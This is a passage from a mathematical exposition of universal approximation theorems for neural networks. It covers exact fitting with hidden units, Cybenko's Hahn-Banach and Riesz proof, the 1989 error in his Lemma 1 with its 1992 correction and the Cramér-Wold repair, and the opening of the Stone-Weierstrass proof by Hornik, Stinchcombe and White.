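With several inputs, we first choose a vector p for which the numbers p·x₁, …, p·x_N are all different. Such a vector exists because the unsuitable ones lie on finitely many flat surfaces through the origin, which cannot fill the space. The one-input construction then works with p·x in place of x. This resembles Nilsson's 1965 argument for splitting points into two groups, but here the target values can be arbitrary.

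The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so its units are never fully off or on. Hornik and colleagues state that the proof still works for any squashing function "with some tedious modifications", which they omit. One way to complete the proof is to write the values of the N units at the N points as a square table. For units that are fully on or off, the table has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1. Steep logistic units produce almost the same table, so the determinant is still nonzero and the equations for the output weights have an exact solution. Pinkus (1999) proves in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* that N units are enough for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

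N units are sometimes far more than necessary. The parity of 20 binary inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. There are 1,048,576 input combinations, but parity depends only on the number of ones. Setting p = (1, 1, …, 1) makes p·x equal to this number, which has 21 possible values, so 21 hidden units reproduce parity exactly. Pinkus cites a 1988 result by Baum that about N/n threshold units, where n is the number of inputs, are enough to split N points into two classes if the points are generic (have no special alignment). For 1,000 points with 20 inputs, that is 50 units.

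Research on exact fitting has since moved to deep networks. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) studies networks with the activation function max(0, t) and targets from a finite list of labels. For a fixed number of inputs, and points that are not too close together, the number of parameters can be as low as roughly the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. For arbitrary real targets, Yang and Yang cite a proof that the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to N. The 1989 construction grows at this rate because all its units share the vector p, so it needs only n numbers for p and three more for each unit.

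An exact fit at the N points does not determine what the network does between them. In the example with the ramp, the output stays at 5 from x = 1 to x = 2 and then falls to 1 at x = 3, whatever the target function does there. Theorem 2.4 controls the error between the points but does not specify the number of units.

### Several outputs and several layers

Corollary 2.6 extends the results to functions with s outputs. The outputs share the hidden units but have separate output weights. For Theorem 2.4, one approximates each output to within ε/s by its own sum network, then puts all the hidden units in one layer, with each output giving zero weight to the units from the other networks. The total error, measured as the sum of the outputs' errors, is then less than ε. The same method works for Cybenko's theorem, as *Mathematics of Data Science* notes.

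Corollary 2.7 establishes that networks with any fixed number of hidden layers are also universal approximators. This does not follow immediately, because each additional layer applies the squashing function again, and the network has to compensate for the distortion. Hornik and colleagues show by induction that it can. The corollary does not establish that deeper networks are more efficient.

### The two papers side by side

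| Result | Activation function | Domain | Targets | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko, Theorem 2 | Continuous, sigmoidal | Unit cube | Continuous functions | Uniform |
| Cybenko, Theorem 3 | Continuous, sigmoidal | Unit cube | Decision functions for finitely many measurable classes | Uniform, outside a set of volume at most ε |
| Cybenko, Theorem 4 | Bounded, measurable, sigmoidal | Unit cube | Integrable functions | Average |
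| Hornik and colleagues, Theorem 2.4, first part | Squashing | Every compact set | Continuous functions | Uniform |
| Hornik and colleagues, Theorem 2.4, second part | Squashing | Whole space, with any probability distribution | Borel measurable functions | In measure |
| Hornik and colleagues, Corollary 2.2 | Squashing | Whole space, if some compact set has probability 1 | Functions with a finite average of \|g\|ᵖ | L^p, for finite p ≥ 1 |

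For uniform approximation of continuous functions, each paper's theorem covers some activation functions that the other's does not. Only Theorem 2.4 of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White covers the threshold function, which is a squashing function but is not continuous. A logistic curve with a bump added, so that it is no longer monotone, is still continuous and sigmoidal, so only Cybenko's Theorem 2 covers it. Both theorems apply to every continuous squashing function, including the logistic function.

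Hornik and colleagues describe Cybenko's result as "contained in Theorem 2.4", which is correct only for monotone activation functions. They add that their conclusion holds for any measurable activation function whose sum networks can uniformly approximate some squashing function on compact sets. This extension includes many non-monotone functions, but one has to verify the condition for each.

Later accounts sometimes give the 1989 theorem different conditions. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, states it for bounded, continuous and non-constant activation functions. These conditions come from Hornik (1991) and exclude the threshold function, which the 1989 theorem was meant to cover.

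A function can also lack both properties, as a threshold function with a bump added does. Lee Jones covered this case with a constructive proof. Cybenko lists it as a 1988 technical report, and it was published in 1990. According to Pinkus, the proof requires only that the sigmoidal function be bounded.

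## How does Cybenko's proof by the Hahn-Banach theorem work?

Cybenko proved his theorem by contradiction, without constructing a network. He showed that if sum networks could not approximate every continuous function on the cube, there would be a nonzero distribution of positive and negative charge on the cube against which every hidden unit had an integral of zero. He then argued that no such distribution can exist if the units are sigmoidal. The proof extends a familiar fact about planes in three-dimensional space to spaces of functions.

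### Perpendicular vectors

The weighted sums of the vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) do not fill three-dimensional space, because all three vectors lie in one plane through the origin. The vector v = (1, −1, 1) is perpendicular to that plane, since its dot products with the three vectors, 1 − 1 + 0, 0 − 1 + 1 and 1 − 2 + 1, are all 0. Every weighted sum of the three therefore has dot product 0 with v. The vector (1, 0, 0) has dot product 1 with v, so no weighted sum equals it.

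If (1, 0, 1) replaces (1, 2, 1), a vector v perpendicular to all three vectors must satisfy v₁ + v₂ = 0, v₂ + v₃ = 0 and v₁ + v₃ = 0. The first two equations give v₁ = v₃, and the third then makes both of them 0, so v = 0. No plane contains these three vectors, and their weighted sums fill the space.

This test works for every *linear subspace*, a set that contains all weighted sums of its members. In three dimensions, the linear subspaces are the origin, the lines and planes through it, and the whole space. If a subspace is not the whole space, some nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of it. We can therefore prove that a subspace is the whole space by showing that only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of it. The test shows that every vector is a weighted sum but does not give the weights.

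Subtracting the nearest point of the plane from a point outside it gives a vector perpendicular to the plane. The projection theorem (*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, 2026) extends this method to Hilbert spaces, which have a dot product but may have infinitely many dimensions. One example is a space of functions with root-mean-square distance.

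The method fails for uniform distance, which does not come from a dot product. On [0, 1], the constant function 1 is at distance at least 1 from every multiple cx of the function x, because cx is 0 at x = 0. The distance is exactly 1 for every c between 0 and 2, so there are infinitely many nearest multiples and no reason to treat one of the differences 1 − cx as the perpendicular one. The proof needs a substitute for perpendicular vectors that does not rely on a dot product.

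### Linear functionals

Taking the dot product with v turns each vector into a number. A *linear functional* L does the same for functions. It assigns a number L(f) to each continuous function f on the cube in such a way that

L(αf + βg) = αL(f) + βL(g)

for all functions f and g and all numbers α and β. The functional is *bounded* if there is a constant C such that |L(f)| ≤ C · max |f| for every f.

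On [0, 1], the value f(1/2) is a bounded linear functional with C = 1, and so is the area under the graph of f. The combination f(0) − 2f(1/2) + f(1) is another, with C = 4. The slope at 0 is linear but not bounded, even among functions that have a slope there, because functions with small values, such as 0.01 sin(10000x), can have large slopes.

Bounded functionals can prove that approximation is impossible. Suppose that L(G) = 0 for every G in some class of functions. Then for any continuous f, we have L(f) = L(f) − L(G) = L(f − G), and therefore

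|L(f)| ≤ C · d(f, G),

where d is the uniform distance. Every function in the class is at least |L(f)|/C away from f. If L(f) is not zero, the class is not dense.

The activation function σ(t) = t is a simple example. With one input, its sum networks are the functions a + cx, whose graphs are straight lines. The functional L(f) = f(0) − 2f(1/2) + f(1) is zero for all of them, since a − 2(a + c/2) + (a + c) = 0, but for f(x) = x² it is 0 − 1/2 + 1 = 1/2. The bound |L(f)| ≤ C max|f| holds with C = 4, so every straight line differs from x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on [0, 1]. The line x − 1/8 has a maximum error of exactly 1/8, reached at 0, 1/2 and 1.

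### The Hahn-Banach theorem

The Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that such a functional exists whenever a linear subspace is not dense. It applies to a subspace R that is *closed*, meaning that R contains every function its members can approximate as closely as desired, and *proper*, meaning that R does not contain all continuous functions. In the form that Cybenko uses, the theorem states:

If R is a closed proper linear subspace of the continuous functions on the cube, some nonzero bounded linear functional L satisfies L(g) = 0 for every g in R.

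Here L ≠ 0 means that L(f) is nonzero for at least one f. Negrini (2019), in *Universal Approximation Theorem, G. Cybenko*, states a sharper version. If f is at distance γ > 0 from R, there is an L that is zero on R, satisfies L(f) = γ and is bounded with C = 1. In the straight-line example, dividing the three-point functional by 4 gives such an L. Its value at x² is 1/8, the distance from x² to the nearest line.

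The theorem that Hans Hahn and Stefan Banach proved independently in the late 1920s is about extending functionals. It states that a bounded linear functional on a subspace always extends to the whole space without any increase in C. The sharper version follows in a few lines. Take a function f at distance γ from R, and consider the functions g + tf, where g is in R and t is a number. On these functions, define

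L(g + tf) = tγ.

This makes L zero on R and equal to γ at f. L is also bounded with C = 1. If t is not 0, then g + tf = t(f + g/t). The function −g/t belongs to R, so it is at least γ away from f, and the maximum of |g + tf| is at least |t|γ, which is |L(g + tf)|. The extension theorem then guarantees that suitable values of L exist for all the other continuous functions, but it gives no formula for them.

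### The Riesz representation theorem

The Riesz representation theorem expresses this functional concretely in terms of a *signed measure*. A signed measure μ assigns each region of the cube a number that may be positive, negative or zero, like the net electric charge in that region. It is *finite* if the total amount of charge, ignoring signs, is finite.

The integral ∫ h dμ multiplies the value of h at each point by the charge there and adds up the results. If μ consists of charges q₁, q₂ and q₃ at the points p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

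∫ h dμ = q₁h(p₁) + q₂h(p₂) + q₃h(p₃).

If the charge has a density ρ(x) instead, the integral is the ordinary integral of h(x)ρ(x). A measure can also combine point charges with spread-out charge, or concentrate charge along curves and surfaces.

The Riesz theorem states that for every bounded linear functional L on the continuous functions on the cube, there is exactly one finite signed measure μ (with a technical condition, regularity, that holds automatically on the cube) such that

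L(h) = ∫ h dμ for every continuous h.

For the functional h(0) − 2h(1/2) + h(1), μ consists of charges 1, −2 and 1 at 0, 1/2 and 1. The smallest C is the total charge, ignoring signs, which here is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. According to Berzal, Frigyes Riesz introduced the theorem in 1909 for functions on the unit interval, and Shizuo Kakutani extended it in 1941 to a class of compact spaces that includes the cube.

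L determines μ because its values give the charge in any closed region D. Cybenko's treatment of decision regions uses a function f_ε that equals 1 on D and falls to 0 at a distance of ε from D. As ε shrinks to 0, f_ε approaches the function that is 1 on D and 0 elsewhere, and L(f_ε) tends to the charge in D.

L is defined only for continuous h, but the integral against μ that the theorem provides is also defined for many discontinuous functions, such as one that equals 1 on a half-space and 0 outside it. Cybenko uses such integrals in the second half of his proof.

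### From approximation to measures

Cybenko calls an activation function σ *discriminatory* if the zero measure is the only finite signed measure μ on the cube for which

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every weight vector w and every bias b.

In other words, every nonzero distribution of charge gives a nonzero integral for at least one hidden unit.

Negrini gives the constant σ(t) = 1/2 as an example of a function that is not discriminatory. With one input, let the charge have density −1 on the left half of [0, 1] and +1 on the right half. Every hidden unit equals 1/2 everywhere, so its integral against this charge is half the total charge, which is 0. The function σ(t) = t is not discriminatory either, because every straight line has an integral of 0 against charges of 1, −2 and 1 at the points 0, 1/2 and 1.

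Cybenko's Theorem 1 states that if σ is continuous and discriminatory, sum networks with activation function σ are dense in the continuous functions on the cube. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let S be the set of all sum networks with activation function σ. Adding two networks or multiplying one by a number gives another network, so S is a linear subspace. As Berzal points out, this requires the number of hidden units to be unrestricted, because the sum of two networks with N units each may need 2N.
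2. Let R consist of all the continuous functions that members of S can approximate as closely as desired, including the members of S themselves. R is a closed linear subspace. Suppose that S is not dense. Then some continuous function is not in R, so R is proper.
3. By the Hahn-Banach theorem, there is a bounded linear functional L that is not zero but satisfies L(g) = 0 for every g in R.
4. By the Riesz theorem, there is a finite signed measure μ such that L(h) = ∫ h dμ for every continuous h. Since L is not zero, neither is μ.
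5. A single hidden unit σ(w·x + b) is a sum network with one unit and output weight 1, so it belongs to S and therefore to R. Hence ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b.
6. Since σ is discriminatory, μ must be zero. This contradicts step 4, so S is dense.

The hidden units correspond to the three vectors in the three-dimensional example, and μ corresponds to v. There is one unit for each choice of w and b, so μ must satisfy infinitely many equations.

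Only step 5 depends on the special form of a hidden unit, and Cybenko notes that the argument is "quite general". Steps 2 to 4 show that if a linear subspace of the continuous functions on the cube is not dense, there is a nonzero finite signed measure against which every function in the subspace integrates to zero. The converse follows from the inequality |L(f)| ≤ C · d(f, G). *Universality of physical neural networks with multivariate nonlinearity* (2025) uses the same criterion for networks whose nonlinear functions take several variables.

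Conversely, a continuous σ must be discriminatory if its sum networks are dense. Theorem 1 therefore replaces the question about approximation with an equivalent question about measures, but it does not show that any particular activation function works. Cybenko's Lemma 1 states that every bounded, measurable sigmoidal function is discriminatory. All continuous sigmoidal functions are bounded and measurable, so the lemma and Theorem 1 together give Theorem 2.

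### Making a hidden unit steeper

To prove Lemma 1, suppose that μ gives every hidden unit an integral of zero. The goal is to show that μ is zero. Choose a weight vector w and a bias b, and consider

σ(λ(w·x + b) + φ),

where λ is a positive number and φ is any number. This is also a hidden unit, with weight vector λw and bias λb + φ, so its integral is zero for every λ and φ.

As λ grows, the unit becomes a steep step, tending to 1 where w·x + b > 0 and to 0 where w·x + b < 0. On the boundary, where w·x + b = 0, the factor λ has no effect, and the unit equals σ(φ) for every λ. The table shows these values for a logistic unit with one input, w = 1, b = −0.5 and φ = 2, whose boundary is the point x = 0.5:

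| λ | x = 0.4 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7311 | 0.8808 | 0.9526 |
| 50 | 0.0474 | 0.8808 | 0.9991 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.8808 | 1.0000 |

The number φ thus sets the height at the boundary, while its influence everywhere else disappears as λ grows.

The integral is zero for every finite λ. To conclude that the integral of the limit is also zero, Cybenko uses Lebesgue's bounded convergence theorem, since the convergence is not uniform. For any λ, some points are so close to the boundary that the unit's output is still near σ(φ). The theorem states that if a sequence of functions converges at every point and a single bound holds for all of them, their integrals against a finite measure converge to the integral of the limit.

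The bounded convergence theorem can fail without a common bound on the functions. For example, the functions that equal k for 0 < x < 1/k and 0 elsewhere, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, tend to 0 at every point, but the area under each graph is 1. Hidden units cannot behave like this if σ is bounded, because changing λ does not change the range of values that σ can take. The theorem is usually stated for positive measures, so one applies it separately to the positive and negative parts of μ and subtracts the results.

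Let H be the half-space where w·x + b > 0, and let Π be its boundary, where w·x + b = 0 (in both cases, only the part inside the cube). The limit function is 1 on H, σ(φ) on Π and 0 everywhere else, so its integral is μ(H) + σ(φ)μ(Π). Bounded convergence therefore gives

μ(H) + σ(φ)μ(Π) = 0 for every φ.

Cybenko concludes directly from this equation that all half-spaces have measure zero. Mukherjee and Talukdar include the missing step. μ(H) and μ(Π) do not depend on φ. As φ tends to minus infinity, σ(φ) tends to 0, so μ(H) = 0. As φ tends to plus infinity, σ(φ) tends to 1, so μ(H) + μ(Π) = 0, and therefore μ(Π) = 0.

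Berzal reaches the same conclusion by choosing two values of φ at which σ differs and subtracting one equation from the other. For the logistic function, φ = 0 and φ = 2 give

μ(H) + 0.5μ(Π) = 0 and μ(H) + 0.8808μ(Π) = 0.

Subtracting leaves 0.3808μ(Π) = 0, so μ(Π) is zero, and then so is μ(H).

The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* omits φ, which makes this step harder. For the logistic function, the proof yields only μ(H) + ½μ(Π) = 0. A charge of 2 on the boundary and −1 on each side would satisfy this equation, even with the direction of w reversed. Without φ, one can complete the argument by comparing parallel boundaries. They do not overlap, so at most countably many of them can have nonzero charge. Each open half-space is therefore the limit of slightly smaller ones whose boundaries have zero charge. The equation gives zero charge for the smaller half-spaces, and hence for the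 original one.

### Three charges on a line

With one input and only three charges, the information about half-spaces is enough to finish the proof by hand. Suppose μ consists of unknown charges q₁ at 0.2, q₂ at 0.5 and q₃ at 0.9. In one dimension a half-space is a half-line. The half-line x > 0.7 contains only the last point, x > 0.3 contains the last two, and x > 0.1 contains all three. Since each half-line has zero total charge,

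q₃ = 0,

q₂ + q₃ = 0,

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0.

The first equation removes q₃, the second then removes q₂, and the third removes q₁. All three charges are zero.

One can watch the first equation emerge from actual hidden units. For the logistic unit σ(λ(x − 0.7)), the assumption that the integral is zero becomes

q₁σ(−0.5λ) + q₂σ(−0.2λ) + q₃σ(0.2λ) = 0.

At λ = 10, the three coefficients are about 0.0067, 0.1192 and 0.8808, so q₁ and q₂ could still offset q₃. At λ = 100, the first two coefficients are within 0.00000001 of 0, and the third is within 0.00000001 of 1. The equation holds for every λ and the charges are fixed, so taking the limit as λ grows gives q₃ = 0.

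The charges 1, −2 and 1 at 0, 1/2 and 1, which gave every straight line an integral of zero, fail this test because the half-line x > 0.7 contains a charge of 1. The integral is nonzero even for a moderately steep logistic unit such as σ(10x − 7), for which it is 0.0009 − 2 × 0.1192 + 0.9526, or about 0.715.

For charge spread out along a line, zero charge on every half-line is still enough to show that μ = 0. The charge between two points is the difference between the charges of two half-lines, so every interval has zero charge, and a measure that is zero on every interval is zero. With two or more inputs, subtracting parallel half-spaces isolates only strips or slabs that cross the entire cube, and positive and negative charges could cancel within each one. Lemma 1 therefore needs another argument to get from half-spaces to μ = 0. Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation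 Theorem*, accepts the proof up to this step but finds a mistake in the printed version of the step.

### What the proof does not provide

The proof does not construct a network. The functional L and the measure μ exist only under the assumption that sum networks are not dense, which the proof shows to be false. The six steps do not use the tolerance ε, and the target function appears in them only as an unspecified function outside R. The argument is the same whether one hidden unit reproduces the target exactly or the target requires millions, so it does not show how many units a given target needs.

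In three dimensions, it is easy to supply what the perpendicularity test leaves out. Once we know that the weighted sums of (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) fill the space, solving three linear equations gives

(1, 0, 0) = ½(1, 1, 0) − ½(0, 1, 1) + ½(1, 0, 1).

The proof does not show how to choose a network's output weights, the number of hidden units, or the weights and biases inside those units. *Mathematics of Data Science* therefore describes it as nonconstructive.

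Cybenko acknowledges that he has "focused only on existence" and says that how many hidden units are needed is an important open question. He suspects "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of them, because approximation problems tend to become rapidly harder as the number of variables grows (the curse of dimensionality).

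## Why must a measure that is zero on every half-space be zero, and what was wrong with the printed proof?

At this point in the proof of Lemma 1, μ is a finite signed measure on the cube that assigns zero to every half-space and every hyperplane. Cybenko remarks that the rest would be trivial if μ were a positive measure. Some half-space contains the whole cube, so the cube has measure zero, and a positive measure can't assign more to a part than to the whole. A signed measure can assign zero to the whole cube without being zero everywhere, because its positive and negative parts can cancel.

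### Charges that some directions miss

Suppose a signed measure consists of charges of 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and charges of −1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A half-plane with a vertical or horizontal boundary contains no corner of this square, two neighbouring corners or all four, so its charge is always zero. The charge can be nonzero only if the boundary is slanted. For example, the half-plane x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 contains only (1, 1) and has charge 1.

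For any finite list of directions, some nonzero arrangement of charges has total charge zero on every half-space whose weight vector w is on the list. We can build one by subtracting from any arrangement a copy of it shifted by a nonzero vector a perpendicular to w. The shift does not change w·x, so every half-space with weight vector w contains equal charge from the original and the copy, and their difference has total charge zero there. Repeating this for each direction gives an arrangement that works for the whole list. The square comes from a single charge at the origin after shifts of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A further shift of (1, −1) leaves six alternating charges at the corners of a hexagon, and their total is also zero on every half-plane with w = (1, 1). Scaled down, these arrangements fit inside the unit square. A proof that μ = 0 therefore has to use infinitely many directions.

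### From half-spaces to waves

Cybenko treats one direction at a time. For a fixed w, the number w·x gives each point of the cube a position on a line. Moving all the charge to these positions produces a signed measure ν on the line, the *projection* of μ:

ν(E) = μ({x in the cube: w·x is in E}).

For the square and w = (1, 1), the corners map to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so ν has charges 1, −2 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2. For w = (1, 0), each positive charge maps to the same point as a negative one, so the charges cancel and ν is zero.

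For a bounded function h of one variable, define

F(h) = ∫ h(w·x) dμ(x),

which is the integral of h against ν. If h equals 1 on the half-line t > c and 0 elsewhere, F(h) is the charge of the half-space w·x > c, which is zero. Subtracting one half-line from another gives an interval, so F is also zero for a function that equals 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. Since F is linear, it is zero for every *step function*, a finite weighted sum of such functions.

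The printed proof next extends this from step functions to the cosine and the sine, and the error lies in how it does so. The extension itself is correct, and it gives F(cos) = 0 and F(sin) = 0. With e^(it) = cos t + i sin t, the two equations combine into one:

μ̂(w) = ∫ e^(iw·x) dμ(x) = 0.

The function μ̂ is the *Fourier transform* of μ. Each value μ̂(w) is the integral of a wave against μ. The wave varies in the direction of w and oscillates faster when w is longer. Since w was arbitrary, μ̂ is zero everywhere.

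For the square,

μ̂(w) = 1 − e^(iw₁) − e^(iw₂) + e^(i(w₁ + w₂)) = (1 − e^(iw₁))(1 − e^(iw₂)).

This is zero whenever w lies on a coordinate axis, because the projected charges cancel in those two directions, but it is 4 at w = (π, π). Boman and Lindskog show in *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems* (2018) that the values of μ̂ along a line through the origin are the Fourier transform of the projection of μ in that direction. The projections in all directions therefore determine μ̂ everywhere.

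It remains to show that a measure μ with zero Fourier transform is zero. Cybenko cites a textbook for this and later points out that it implicitly uses the density of trigonometric polynomials, which means that finite sums of the waves cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) can uniformly approximate every continuous function f on the cube. Let T be such a sum within ε of f. Every wave has integral zero against μ, so T does too, and the integral of f against μ has absolute value at most ε times the total variation of μ. This holds for every ε > 0, so every continuous function has integral zero against μ. By the Riesz theorem, only one measure represents the zero functional, so μ = 0.

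### The error of 1989

To get from step functions to the cosine and sine, Cybenko wrote that F is zero for every "simple function", which he defined as a sum of functions that equal 1 on an interval. He then said that simple functions are dense in L^∞(ℝ), the space of bounded measurable functions on the whole line. Distance in this space is uniform distance, except that it ignores differences on sets of length zero. Since F is bounded, density would imply that F is zero for every function in the space.

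However, step functions are not dense on the whole line. A step function has finitely many intervals, so it is constant beyond the last endpoint, while sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. The distance between them is therefore at least 1. The same is true for cos x, and the proof needs both functions.

Wang, who proves the weaker bound of 1/2, traces the mistake to terminology. A simple function, as usually defined, takes finitely many values and may take each one on any measurable set. These functions are dense, because rounding a bounded function down to a multiple of 0.01 produces a simple function less than 0.01 away. But rounding sin x this way requires infinitely many intervals, because the sine keeps returning to each range of values. Linearity shows only that F is zero for step functions, which use finitely many intervals, so the density of simple functions does not complete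 the proof.

### The 1992 correction

In the one-page *Correction Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1992) acknowledged that the proof of Lemma 1 was incorrect. The correction replaces the whole line with a compact interval J that contains w·x for every x in the cube. Cybenko thanked Raymond T. Melton, who, in a personal communication of 26 March 1992, had pointed out the error and supplied a proof that the Fourier transform must be zero. He also noted that Dahmen and Micchelli had used the same technique in 1987 to reduce density questions in several dimensions to one dimension.

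The change loses nothing, because F(h) does not depend on the values of h outside J. With two inputs and w = (3, −2), for example, w·x always lies between −2 and 3. Divide J = [−2, 3] into 500 intervals of length 0.01, and let s be the step function whose value on each interval is the cosine of the midpoint. The slope of the cosine never exceeds 1 in size, so s is within 0.005 of the cosine on J. Since F(s) = 0,

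|F(cos)| = |F(cos − s)| ≤ 0.005 · (total charge, ignoring signs).

Shorter intervals make the bound as small as desired, so F(cos) = 0. The same argument shows that F(sin) = 0, and the rest of the proof holds.

Taken literally, the corrected text is still wrong, because it now states that sums over intervals are dense in L^∞(J), which is false even for J = [0, 1]. Suppose we remove an open interval of length 1/4 from the middle of [0, 1], then one of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces after that, and so on. The removed lengths add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so what remains is a closed set C of length 1/2 that contains no interval.

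Let h equal 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. A step function divides [0, 1] into finitely many intervals and is constant on each. At least one of these intervals contains a part of C of positive length. It also contains part of a gap, because C contains no interval. On this interval h equals 0 on one set of positive length and 1 on another, so the step function differs from h by at least 1/2 on one of those sets. The proof still works because it needs step functions to approximate only the cosine and sine, which are continuous.

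### A shorter repair

A different argument avoids approximation by step functions. The projected measure ν is zero on every interval, and every open set on the line is a union of countably many disjoint open intervals, so ν is zero on every open set. The complement of a closed set is open and the total charge is zero, so ν is also zero on every closed set. Every Borel set contains closed subsets that leave out as little charge as desired, even when negative charge is counted as positive. So ν is zero on every Borel set, and F(h) = 0 for every bounded Borel function h, including the cosine, the sine and the function that equals 1 on C.

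Bounded Borel functions are also the right domain for F, because functions that differ only on a set of length zero are equal in L^∞, but F can take different values on them. Suppose the input is one-dimensional, w = 1, and μ is a single charge of 1 at x = 1/2. The function that equals 1 at t = 1/2 and 0 elsewhere is zero in L^∞, but F assigns it the value 1. This μ is not zero on every half-space, but the proof has to define F before it can show that μ has no such charges.

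### The Cramér-Wold theorem

The fact Cybenko needed follows from a theorem that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936: the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution on n-dimensional space. The measure μ is the difference μ₊ − μ₋ of two positive measures. Since μ is zero on every half-space, μ₊ and μ₋ agree on every half-space. Some half-spaces contain the whole cube, so μ₊ and μ₋ have the same total. If the total is zero, so is μ. Otherwise, dividing both by the total gives two probability distributions that agree on every half-space. By the Cramér-Wold theorem they are equal, so μ = 0.

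Boman and Lindskog state the result directly for finite signed measures and assume only that the measure is zero on almost all half-spaces. They connect it with the Radon transform, which gives the integral of a density over each line in the plane, or over each flat surface in higher dimensions. Medical scanners use the same mathematics to reconstruct an image from measurements along lines. The charge of a half-space is the sum of the charges of its parallel slices, so knowing the charge of every half-space is equivalent to knowing the charge of every slice.

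The measure has to be finite, which the Riesz theorem guarantees for μ. Boman and Lindskog point out that densities with infinite charge near the origin can have an integral of zero over every flat surface that misses the origin. One example in the plane is

(x₁³ − 3x₁x₂²)/(x₁² + x₂²)³.

Every half-plane whose closure avoids the origin then has zero charge, although the density is not zero.

Like Cybenko's proof, the textbook proof of the Cramér-Wold theorem uses Fourier transforms, and for many years Patrick Billingsley's probability textbook stated that no other proof was known. Walther found one in 1997, and Lyons and Zumbrun (2016) gave a shorter one in *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*. Their proof starts from a measure on half-spaces that goes back to Crofton in 1868. This measure treats all positions and directions alike, and the set of half-spaces that contain exactly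 one of two given points has measure equal to the distance between them.

Suppose μ is zero on every half-space, and fix a point y. For any half-space S, the points that its boundary separates from y make up either S or its complement, both of which have zero charge. Adding up over all half-spaces gives

D(y) = ∫ |y − x| dμ(x) = 0 for every y.

The function D determines μ. In one dimension, charges of 1, −2 and 1 at 0, 1/2 and 1 make D a tent function that rises from 0 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at y = 1. Its slope changes by 2, −4 and 2 at these points, twice the charge at each. In three dimensions, applying the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate) to D twice gives μ, up to a constant factor. In 2m − 1 dimensions, m applications are enough. Lyons and Zumbrun treat an even number of dimensions by placing the measure in a space with one more dimension.

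*Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also relies on this theorem. It applies the theorem's proof to a signed measure known to vanish only on half-spaces with certain directions. These directions are enough to make the measure's Fourier transform zero on a dense set, and because the transform is continuous, it is zero everywhere.

### Recent accounts of the error

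In a note of August 2025, Wang correctly points out that the printed proof contains a false statement, but does not mention the 1992 correction. Wang writes that the mistake "might not be easily fixable" along the lines of Cybenko's idea, and poses as an open question whether a finite signed measure on the cube must be zero if it is zero on all half-spaces and their boundaries. Wang suggests that the answer is "probably negative", because half-planes seem too large to determine a measure. The Cramér-Wold theorem shows that the answer is yes. Wang appears not to have revised the note since.

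Wang compares the question with a similar one about balls, where the answer depends on the space. Roy Davies constructed a compact metric space with two different probability measures that agree on every closed ball. Results of Besicovitch rule this out for subsets of ordinary n-dimensional space.

Mukherjee and Talukdar's May 2026 survey repeats the original error without mentioning the correction. They write that finite weighted sums of indicator functions of intervals are dense in L^∞(ℝ). Because they specify intervals, the claim is false however one reads "simple function". Their conclusion is still correct, and restricting the cosine and sine to a compact interval repairs the proof.

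Berzal's report of November 2026 cites the correction and uses the compact interval J. Instead of density, it uses the bounded convergence theorem and simple functions that converge to h at every point. The proof works for the cosine and sine, because these simple functions can be step functions. It has a gap for a general bounded measurable h, because the report uses "simple function" in both senses. The report shows that F is zero for sums over intervals, but the simple functions that approximate h may need more complicated sets. A footnote also repeats the claim of density on J, citing a theorem about simple functions in the usual sense.

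## How does the proof of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White by the Stone-Weierstrass theorem work?

The proof of Theorem 2.4 begins with networks whose activation function is the cosine. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem implies that these networks are dense in the continuous functions on any compact set. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White then approximate each cosine with hidden units that use the chosen squashing function.

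### The Stone-Weierstrass theorem

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. In 1937 Marshall Stone generalised the result from polynomials to any class of functions that shares a few of their properties. Let A be a set of continuous real-valued functions on a compact set K, with three properties:

- A is an *algebra*: it contains all sums and products of its members, and all multiples of them by numbers.
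- A *separates points*: for any two different points x and y of K, some f in A has f(x) ≠ f(y).
- A *vanishes nowhere*: for every point x of K, some f in A has f(x) ≠ 0.

The Stone-Weierstrass theorem states that A is then dense in the continuous functions on K. *Density of Neural Network Classes on Compact Subsets of Topological Vector Spaces* (Baghbanbashi and Ghorbanalizadeh, 2026) gives a common variant that replaces the last condition with the stronger requirement that A contain the constant functions.

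The conclusion can fail if any of the conditions is missing. The straight lines a + cx on [0, 1] separate points, vanish nowhere and are closed under sums, but they are not closed under products, since x times x is x². As shown earlier, every straight line differs from x² by at least 1/8 somewhere. The polynomials in x² on [−1, 1] form an algebra that vanishes nowhere, but each has the same value at −1 as at 1. The function x has the values −1 and 1 there, so each of these polynomials differs from it by at least 1 at one of the two points. The polynomials without a constant term on [0, 1] form an algebra that separates points, but they are all 0 at x = 0, so each differs from the constant function 1 by 1 there.

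Because A is closed under products, its members can approximate the maximum and minimum of any two functions in A. If f is in A, so is every polynomial in f without a constant term, and such polynomials can uniformly approximate |f|. The result for the maximum then follows from max(f, g) = (f + g + |f − g|)/2, and the minimum is similar.

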